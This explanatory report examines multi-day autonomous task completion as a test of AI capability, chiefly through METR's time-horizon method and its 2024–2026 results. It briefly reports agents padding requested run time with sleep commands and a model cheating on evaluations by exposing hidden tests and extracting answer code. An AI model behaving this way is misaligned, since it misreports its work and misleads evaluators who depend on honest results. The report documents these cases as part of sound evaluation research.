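# Multi-day autonomous task completion as a test of AI research autonomy

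## What the requirement asks an AI system to do

Multi-day autonomous task completion is the ability of an AI system to finish a task that lasts days or weeks without supervision. It is part of a common definition of "powerful AI" that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, set out in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He repeated the definition in a second essay in January 2026, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a sequel to the first.

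In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei requires a powerful AI to do more than answer questions. People can give it "tasks that take hours, days, or weeks to complete", and it "goes off and does those tasks autonomously, in the way a smart employee would". It may ask for clarification when necessary.

This is the third of six properties in his list. The others are intelligence beyond that of a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields; every interface available to a remote worker; control of robots and laboratory equipment through a computer; enough computing power to run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed; and the ability of those copies to work separately or together. A system could meet the long-task requirement and still fall well short of powerful AI.

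Amodei does not say whose hours, days and weeks he means. The comparison with an employee suggests the time a person would need, and so does the property about speed. At 10 to 100 times human speed, a 40-hour working week would take the system between 24 minutes and four hours, unless it had to wait for an experiment or slower software. If he meant the system's own working time, the test would be far harder, because a single week of continuous running would correspond to between ten months and eight years of one person's work.

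### Three clocks

The systems under test are agents, which are models that act in a loop through tools such as a command line or a web browser. The software that runs the loop and manages the agent's memory is called the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. Any verdict on whether a model meets the requirement therefore applies to that model in a particular harness.

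Public discussion often mixes up three durations that can describe an agent's work. Human time is how long a skilled person would take to do the task. Run time is how long the agent works on it by the clock. Time between interventions is how long the agent works without human help. An intervention is any correction, hint or rescue by a human after the agent receives the task and before it delivers the result.

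Suppose an engineer would need 40 hours to move a company's billing software to a new database. An agent does the job in six hours, with a supervisor correcting a wrong assumption after the first two. The human time is 40 hours, the run time is six hours, and the longest stretch without help is four hours. Someone could report any of the three as the length of the task the agent handled.

Most published measurements use human time, and most of those come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, at which a curve fitted to an agent's results predicts a stated success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has about even odds on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

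METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a time horizon is not the length of time that agents can act autonomously, although the name is easily misread that way. METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Chen and colleagues nevertheless give "autonomy time" as another name for the same metric.

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks with little or no background in each one, so it compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the project could be much quicker. Amodei's smart employee presumably does know the project, so a week of that person's work may be well over a week by METR's measure.

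The parts of the task must also depend on one another. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish within an hour. METR's typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### The 30-hour run

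The best-known claim about long autonomous work comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025), which says the company observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reported that the model built an entire software application in that time with "minimal oversight", whereas Claude Opus 4, released four months earlier, could work autonomously for only seven hours. A year later, Rodriguez described the same run as building a Slack-style app "with no human stepping in", although Fortune had reported some oversight.

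None of these accounts includes a count of interventions or an estimate of how long a person would have needed, so readers cannot tell whether the application would have taken an engineer two days or two months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR's first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, put its 50% horizon at about 4 hours and 49 minutes. This does not conflict with the 30 hours that the earlier model kept working, because the horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

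### Working for a set time and finishing a task

A long run might still suggest that the agent can keep itself usefully busy. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) tested this directly. The benchmark took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, covering programming, computer use, question answering and automated research, and added an instruction to each to work for a full specified number of minutes or hours. Every agent attempted every task three times with three different durations, each typically four times the last (75 seconds, 5 minutes and 20 minutes, for instance). The requested durations ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. A timer outside the agent's environment recorded the run, and the agent decided when to stop, up to a hidden cutoff at twice the task's longest requested duration.

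The agents differed in how closely they kept to the requested time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 39%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 only 4%. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the instruction. When given 16 times as much time for the same task, Fable ran 1.9 times longer, while Astra ran 12.1 times longer. Most of the gap remained when the researchers swapped the two companies' harnesses on a subset of tasks, so the difference comes mainly from the models.

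However, agents that ran for about the requested time did not always spend it working. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify the transcripts of 158 Astra runs. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish and then issued a sleep command to use up the remaining time. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. Extra time usually did not improve the result either. For each of the three agents, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest on nearly two thirds of tasks, and it rose on about a quarter. On one computer-use task where the score did rise, Fable stopped at 36% when the requested time was 15 minutes and reached 100% when it was an hour.

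The evidence on multi-day work is thin, since only four of the 222 tasks came with requests longer than 8.3 hours, and each agent ran each task once per duration. But the results do show that keeping to a requested duration and completing a task are separate abilities. An agent may run for two days but sit idle for part of the second, or stop after 20 minutes because it has finished the task.

### Software tasks and research projects

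The kind of work matters as much as its length. A software task here means a self-contained programming or machine-learning engineering task whose result a program can check. In ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks in AgentTime, the agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, with no internet access, and must write a new implementation from scratch, working out the details by running the original. For a program of moderate size, this could plausibly take an engineer a week, though that figure is only an illustration, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko give no human times for ProgramBench. However hard the task is, the target is fixed from the start, and the agent can compare its copy with the original at any point.

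A research project tries to answer a question whose answer nobody knows, which includes choosing an approach and judging whether the result holds. For example, a laboratory might train a model on longer programming tasks and notice that it has become worse at following short instructions. A researcher takes a week to find out why. She has to decide which explanations deserve an experiment, whether a small difference between two runs is noise, and when the evidence is good enough to stop. She has no answer key to check her conclusion against, so she could finish the project with a wrong answer and not notice.

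Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state "together with a checkable completion criterion". This definition fits the first example well but barely fits the second. Judgement tasks, such as designing a new test for AI models, fall between the two. They have no clear, fast check of success, so experts must judge the quality of the result.

METR built its measurements mainly on software tasks, and until recently few of them were long. Its January 2026 suite, TH1.1, has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more (*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR, 2026). That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite, TH2, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Companies have also begun to test models on tasks this long. Anthropic reported that its Claude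 Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research-and-development tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours, according to a LessWrong post about the model, *Over eight months of progress in two*.

### Five choices in applying the test

Amodei's sentence is a description, and anyone who wants to use it as a test has to settle five things that he leaves open.

| Choice | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
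|---|---|---|
| Which clock | The agent keeps running for days or weeks | A skilled person would need days or weeks |
| What success rate | The agent succeeds in one attempt out of two | The agent succeeds in at least four attempts out of five |
| How many interventions | A human may correct or rescue the agent now and then | The agent gets answers to its own clarifying questions and no other help |
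| Who grades | An automatic check, or the company that built the agent | Independent experts who examine the work itself |
| Which kind of work | Software tasks | Research projects |

Anthropic's 30-hour run meets every requirement in the lenient column for a task lasting about a day, except the success rate, which a single reported run cannot establish. On the published evidence, it meets none of the requirements in the strict column.

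An agent can meet a run-time requirement by waiting, as some of the AgentTime runs did, while an agent fast enough to do a week's work in an afternoon would fail it. Measuring a task by how long it would take a person avoids both problems.

The required success rate can change an AI system's time horizon by an order of magnitude. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder noted. An employer would hardly call someone who failed half their assignments autonomous, so the higher rate seems closer to what Amodei describes. A 99% rate would be closer still, but METR does not report a horizon for it because an accurate estimate would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

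Amodei allows clarifying questions, but some questions are really requests for help. A good employee might ask "Which of these two datasets do you want?", and the strict reading allows that. "Why does my experiment keep failing?" asks the human to do part of the work, so the strict reading counts an answer to it as an intervention. Work may also need correcting after delivery. OpenAI reports how many of its own research tasks agents complete without human intervention, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to fix. A strict grader would mark such an assignment as a failure because it was not finished, even though no one intervened.

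The result also depends on who or what grades the work. Automatic checks are cheap and consistent, but they catch only the problems somebody thought to check for. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people score the work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic result. Companies can observe real work that outsiders never see, but they also have products to sell. Under the strict reading, the graders must be experts with no stake in the answer. Such experts are slow and expensive, and they may disagree with one another when the work is research.

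The last choice is probably the most consequential for questions about research. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the need for mechanical scoring pushes benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. METR concedes much of this, describing its own tasks as cleaner than most paid labour and expecting horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. It also found similar exponential growth in other domains, at different absolute levels, so a software result may still indicate the pace of progress elsewhere. It is less clear how much we can infer from such a result about research judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

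## How to measure the length of task an AI can complete

To calculate a time horizon, METR chooses a set of tasks, times skilled people on them, runs an AI agent on each task several times, fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, and METR still uses it, though it has changed the tasks and the software that runs them. Other researchers could reasonably have made different choices at almost every step, and some of those choices would change the result by a factor of two or more.

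### Choosing the tasks

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, a collection of software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, supplied 97 that take a person between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning engineering problems, which METR counts as eight hours each. The other 66 were "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps of one to 30 seconds that METR wrote to measure models as weak as GPT-2.

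In a three-second task, the agent identifies which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it finds and fixes a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In one of the eight-hour tasks, it rewrites part of a tool for testing trading strategies to try to make it run 30 times faster.

A program scores each task, sometimes with a grade rather than a pass or fail. METR converts these grades to a pass or fail using a threshold set by human performance. On RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. When Kwa and colleagues used the grades without converting them, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They think this overstates the model's ability, because averaging a score of 50% is easier than matching human performance half the time.

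The measured horizon also depends on the mix of tasks. For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from late 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR switched to new evaluation software at the same time, but this had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, for instance, the switch lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon only from 289 to 270 minutes.

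Only a few tasks lie close to any model's horizon, and those tasks largely determine the estimate. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell. Because the task topics were public, a company could raise its model's score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

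In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) examined a related worry by excluding the 34 public tasks in TH1.1. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose five remaining problems are all public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. The likelier explanation is that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench.

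A suite also needs tasks that the model fails. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) explains that METR brackets a model's ability between the tasks it can solve and the ones it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The suite therefore cannot show that a model has a horizon of a 40-hour work week, however good the model is. METR responded to this shortage in TH2, where Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks.

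### Timing people

METR's 2025 paper used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. On the HCAST tasks, contractors worked in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens. The contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other contractors.

METR measures the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, estimates that ordinary averages would increase its task lengths by about 25%.

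The calculation uses only successful attempts, which made up 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues excluded the failures because many had causes that don't apply to an AI. Some people seem to have got bored or lacked the necessary expertise, and the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly and move on. But other failures presumably happened because the task was hard, and excluding those makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The problem is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

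Kwa and colleagues also applied the procedure to the contractors. Their 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low for the same reasons. Still, it shows that the people to whom an AI with an eight-hour horizon is compared do not always finish eight-hour tasks.

Kwa and colleagues also measured how much faster people are when they already know a project. They took several real issues from one of METR's code repositories and compared how long contractors and the repository's maintainers needed to fix them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Another involved adding simple comments to ten Python files. It took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and three AI models from 2024 failed at it in about 30 runs.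 Overall, the contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the maintainers' times did.

If the same ratio applied to long tasks, an eight-hour task in METR's suite would take a maintainer 27 to 96 minutes, and a maintainer's 40-hour week would correspond to a task of 200 to 720 hours by METR's measure. The gap for long tasks is probably smaller. The ratio comes from only four contractor attempts, all on jobs that took a maintainer 20 minutes or less, and learning an unfamiliar codebase takes up a larger share of the time on short jobs.

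SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from issues in open-source projects, offers a little evidence for this. Its annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes, and two of the four took over an hour. On two tasks estimated at one to four hours, the contractors took between two and three hours. Nobody has published a comparable test on week-long tasks.

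METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more. Researchers estimated the rest, sometimes with help from an expert. METR compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and concluded that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, which for a task listed at 16 hours means between four and 64 hours.

These errors don't cancel out, because the tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to be ones that METR overestimated, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. METR's tentative correction would reduce the 50% horizons of the best models by around 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Leaving out people's failed attempts biases the lengths of the measured tasks in the other direction. It is unclear which error is larger.

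### Running the agents

METR gives the agent the same instructions and tools the people had. The agent works until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it can process. In the 2025 paper, METR ran each agent about eight times on each task, but it now does six runs.

The repeated runs show that an AI's chance of success can be far from 50% on individual tasks near its 50% horizon. When GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In 83% of cases, an AI's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected from the standard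 curve if runs were independent. An agent that has failed a long task will therefore often fail it again on a second try.

Before calculating a horizon, METR checks the runs for cheating, defined as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. Software and language models flag suspicious runs, people review them, and METR normally scores confirmed cheating as a failure. Scoring it this way used to have little effect, but it largely determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer.

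| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the runs in which the agent cheated removes all the data on several long tasks, which are needed to estimate a long horizon precisely, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for somebody who wants to delegate a task, because the agent has not done the work they asked for. But the resulting figure of 11.3 hours may underestimate the agent's ability, since an agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly.

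The choice determines whether the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete appears to be well under a 40-hour week or more than six times that. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

### Fitting the curve

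METR now has a human time and a success rate for every task. It assumes that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes the task, t is the task's human time, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR estimates h and β for each agent. h is the 50% horizon, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half. β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A high β means a steep drop around the horizon.

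The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the formula uses natural logarithms, the odds are (h/t)^β.

For each agent, METR finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. METR groups similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, into families. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that large families don't dominate the fit. It calculates confidence intervals by repeating the fit on many random resamples of the families, tasks and runs.

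Turning the formula around gives the horizon for any other success rate:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1, or one quarter. The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β).

### A worked example

In December 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers are enough to recover the model's whole curve. The first is h, and substituting both into the last formula gives 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), so β is about 0.585. With this slope, the odds of success fall by a third each time the task doubles in length.

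An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes, so the odds are (289/480)^0.585, or about 0.74. Dividing 0.74 by 1.74 gives a success rate of 43%. The same calculation works for other lengths:

| Human time | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The figures for 8 and 40 hours are calculated from the fitted curve, not measured. METR's suite had no 40-hour tasks, so the last row also assumes the curve keeps its shape beyond the data.

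The curve is quite flat. It implies that Opus 4.5 would finish more than a fifth of tasks that take a person a week but fail more than a quarter of tasks that take an hour. A supervisor therefore could not assume that the model is safe to leave alone on every task shorter than its 50% horizon.

The estimate of h is very uncertain. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. If the slope is kept fixed, moving h from the bottom of the interval to the top raises the estimated success rate from 30% to 63% on eight-hour tasks and from 14% to 40% on 40-hour tasks.

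Extrapolating to higher success rates is even less safe. The formula would give Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, a figure too unreliable to take literally. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

### How the choice of curve affects the horizon

The December figures also contain an error that METR found later. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often use such penalties to stop a curve from following noise, but this one made every curve too shallow. It lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened the 80% horizons of all models. When METR removed the penalty, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. Opus 4.5's success rates on long tasks were therefore probably somewhat lower than the 43% and 22%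 in the example.

The curve can still give odd results without the penalty. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This hypothetical model is better than the real one, but its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

A model can gain hours of horizon by making careless mistakes on easy tasks, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task.

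METR tried other curves, including a survival model in which the AI can fail at any point during the task. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The curve that best predicted results on held-out task families was a version of the original formula in which all models share one slope. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours instead of 12. Most of the alternative estimates fall within METR's published confidence intervals, and METR still considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

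The time horizon is a weaker measure of autonomy at an 80% success rate than at 50%. METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two numbers as the 50% horizon instead of fitting it separately, so a model that improves only on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

### Are equal multiples of length equal steps in ability?

METR plots horizons on a scale where every doubling takes up the same distance, so the move from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as the move from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The formula likewise assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount.

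Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve that can bend but never fall. They also estimated how hard each task is for AIs based on which AIs solved it. Their model accounts for similarities within a task family and the tendency of repeated runs to agree.

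Difficulty for the AIs barely increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so a 20-minute task was not much harder than a 3-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rose in a nearly straight line. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

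One possible reason is that human time may be a poor measure of how difficult the actual work is in short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of METR's recordings of its contractors and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

The flexible curve predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's approach on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so this re-analysis gives no reason to lower their estimated horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

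Multi-day work is harder to measure because it lies beyond the range of the data. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty need not keep rising in a straight line once tasks take longer than about 30 hours. If the line flattens again, a modest improvement could take a model from one-day tasks to one-month tasks. If it steepens, horizons could stall for a while even as models steadily improve. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading each horizon alongside a plot of how hard tasks of each length are for AIs, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

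## What the measurements of 2024 to 2026 show

In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a 50% horizon of about five minutes on METR's software tasks. Two years later, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, nearly 200 times as long.

The table below follows the leading models between those two points and adds GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model. Most of the values up to November 2025 come from METR's announcement of TH1.1, its January 2026 suite. Lee gives approximate values for o1 and GPT-5.2. The 80% horizons for 2025 are based on METR's original suite, TH1, and come from The Decoder and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The last column shows whether the 50% value dates from before or after March 2026, when METR fixed a fitting error that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons.

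| Model | Released | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | 80% horizon | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | TH1.1 | 5 min | 3 to 10 min | – | Before |
| o1 | December 2024 | TH1.1 | About 40 min | – | – | After |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | TH1.1 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | – | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | TH1.1 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 20 min (TH1) | Before |
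| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 25 min (TH1) | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 27 min (TH1) | Before |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | TH1.1 | About 6 h | – | – | After |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | Just over 1 h | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | TH1.1 | At least 16 h | – | – | After |
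| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | TH1.1 | 11.3 h, counting cheating as failure | 5 to 40 h | – | After |

GPT-5.6 Sol's lower figure depends almost entirely on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated, so it is not evidence that progress reversed.

The intervals of neighbouring models overlap heavily. GPT-5's runs up to eight hours, for example, and Claude Opus 4.5's starts below three. METR may still be able to tell which model is better. Each interval allows for METR having picked a quite different set of tasks, but both models attempted the same ones. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy long tasks, both horizons are too high. The order of the models is therefore more certain than each model's horizon.

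During 2025, the 80% horizon on TH1 rose only from 20 minutes for o3 to 27 for Claude Opus 4.5, while the 50% horizon tripled from 94 to 289 minutes. The fitting error, which shortened the 80% horizons of all models, may explain part of the slower growth.

### How the estimated doubling time changed

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it published a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. The later estimate used a more recent group of models and different tasks, so the two figures alone do not show that progress more than doubled in speed within a year.

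METR published enough figures to separate the two effects:

| Models included | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using TH1 values for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the original tasks, the doubling time is 196 days when calculated from 2019 and 109 days when calculated from 2024, so newer models did improve faster on those tasks. Switching to the new tasks shortens the 2024 figure to 89 days. These doubling times correspond to 1.9, 3.4 and 4.1 doublings per year, so about two thirds of the apparent speed-up comes from the models and one third from the change of tasks.

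The new tasks steepened the trend because they lowered the estimated horizons of old models such as GPT-4 and raised those of recent ones such as GPT-5. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1, so the newer trend is based on fewer data points.

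The March correction affects the horizon's length in hours more than its growth rate. Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled six times in 18 months, or once every three months. Cutting the later value by 20% removes about a third of one doubling, which lengthens the doubling time by only about five days.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, across TH1.1 and TH2, METR's newest suite. That is longer than January's estimate of 89 days and almost identical to the TH1 figure for models since 2024. The increase since January doesn't necessarily mean that progress slowed during 2026, because METR had corrected its fitting procedure, tested newer models and added much longer tasks, and any of these changes could move the estimate by weeks. The difference still matters over a year, when a doubling time of 89 days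 multiplies the horizon by about 17 and one of 110 days by about 10.

An independent re-analysis suggests that the doubling time of METR's time horizons is much better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, dropped METR's assumption that the human time for each task is known exactly, and accounted for small numbers of attempts, failed attempts, and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

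If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would also change the doubling time. For example, if METR's times were right for five-minute tasks but twice too long for five-hour ones, the six doublings between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 would shrink to five, and the doubling time would rise from 3 months to 3.6.

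ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them sooner than its usual contractors. That would make hard tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler ends the analysis by requesting the data needed to check this.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The increase from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours already amounted to more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year. However, she does not take the 12-hour estimate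 literally. The lower end of the interval around it is 5.3 hours, which would mean hardly any progress since Opus 4.5.

### Why readings near the top of a suite are unreliable

Once models can solve nearly every task in an ordinary benchmark, their scores cluster just below the maximum. A time horizon has no maximum, so its confidence interval widens instead, as Lee explains.

Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is a little under half the estimate, while the upper end is more than five times the estimate, because TH1.1 contains few tasks that a model this strong could fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less.

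With so few hard tasks, each one strongly affects the estimate. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours, the figure before the March correction, to something like eight or 20. His colleague David Rein also stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty in the estimates, but only until better models arrive. On TH1, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimate. METR increased the number of such tasks to 31 in TH1.1, and the ratio fell to 2.3. Less than three months after Opus 4.5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Its ratio was 5.5 even with the added tasks, higher than Opus 4.5's on TH1.

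METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview is best read as a lower limit. METR does not trust its task suite above that point, so the model's horizon could be 20 hours or 100. Commentators tended to treat the figure as a measurement anyway. In *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, the technology and growth newsletter *Faster, Please!* passed on METR's warning about noise, but described the model as having completed some tasks that take people roughly 16 hours, which is a weaker achievement than completing half of them.

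In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI progress, objects to the idea that the model had "broken" METR's chart. He points out that the suite lacks enough hard tasks only at a 50% success rate, and still has plenty at 80% or 95%. He is right about the tasks, since a model with an 80% horizon of an hour or two still fails many that METR can time properly. But METR derives the 80% horizon from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so a shortage of hard tasks affects both, even if it affects the 80% horizon less.

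Forty hours is well inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 and at the very edge of the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, so TH1.1 does not establish whether either model would complete half of all tasks that take a person a working week.

### What TH2 adds

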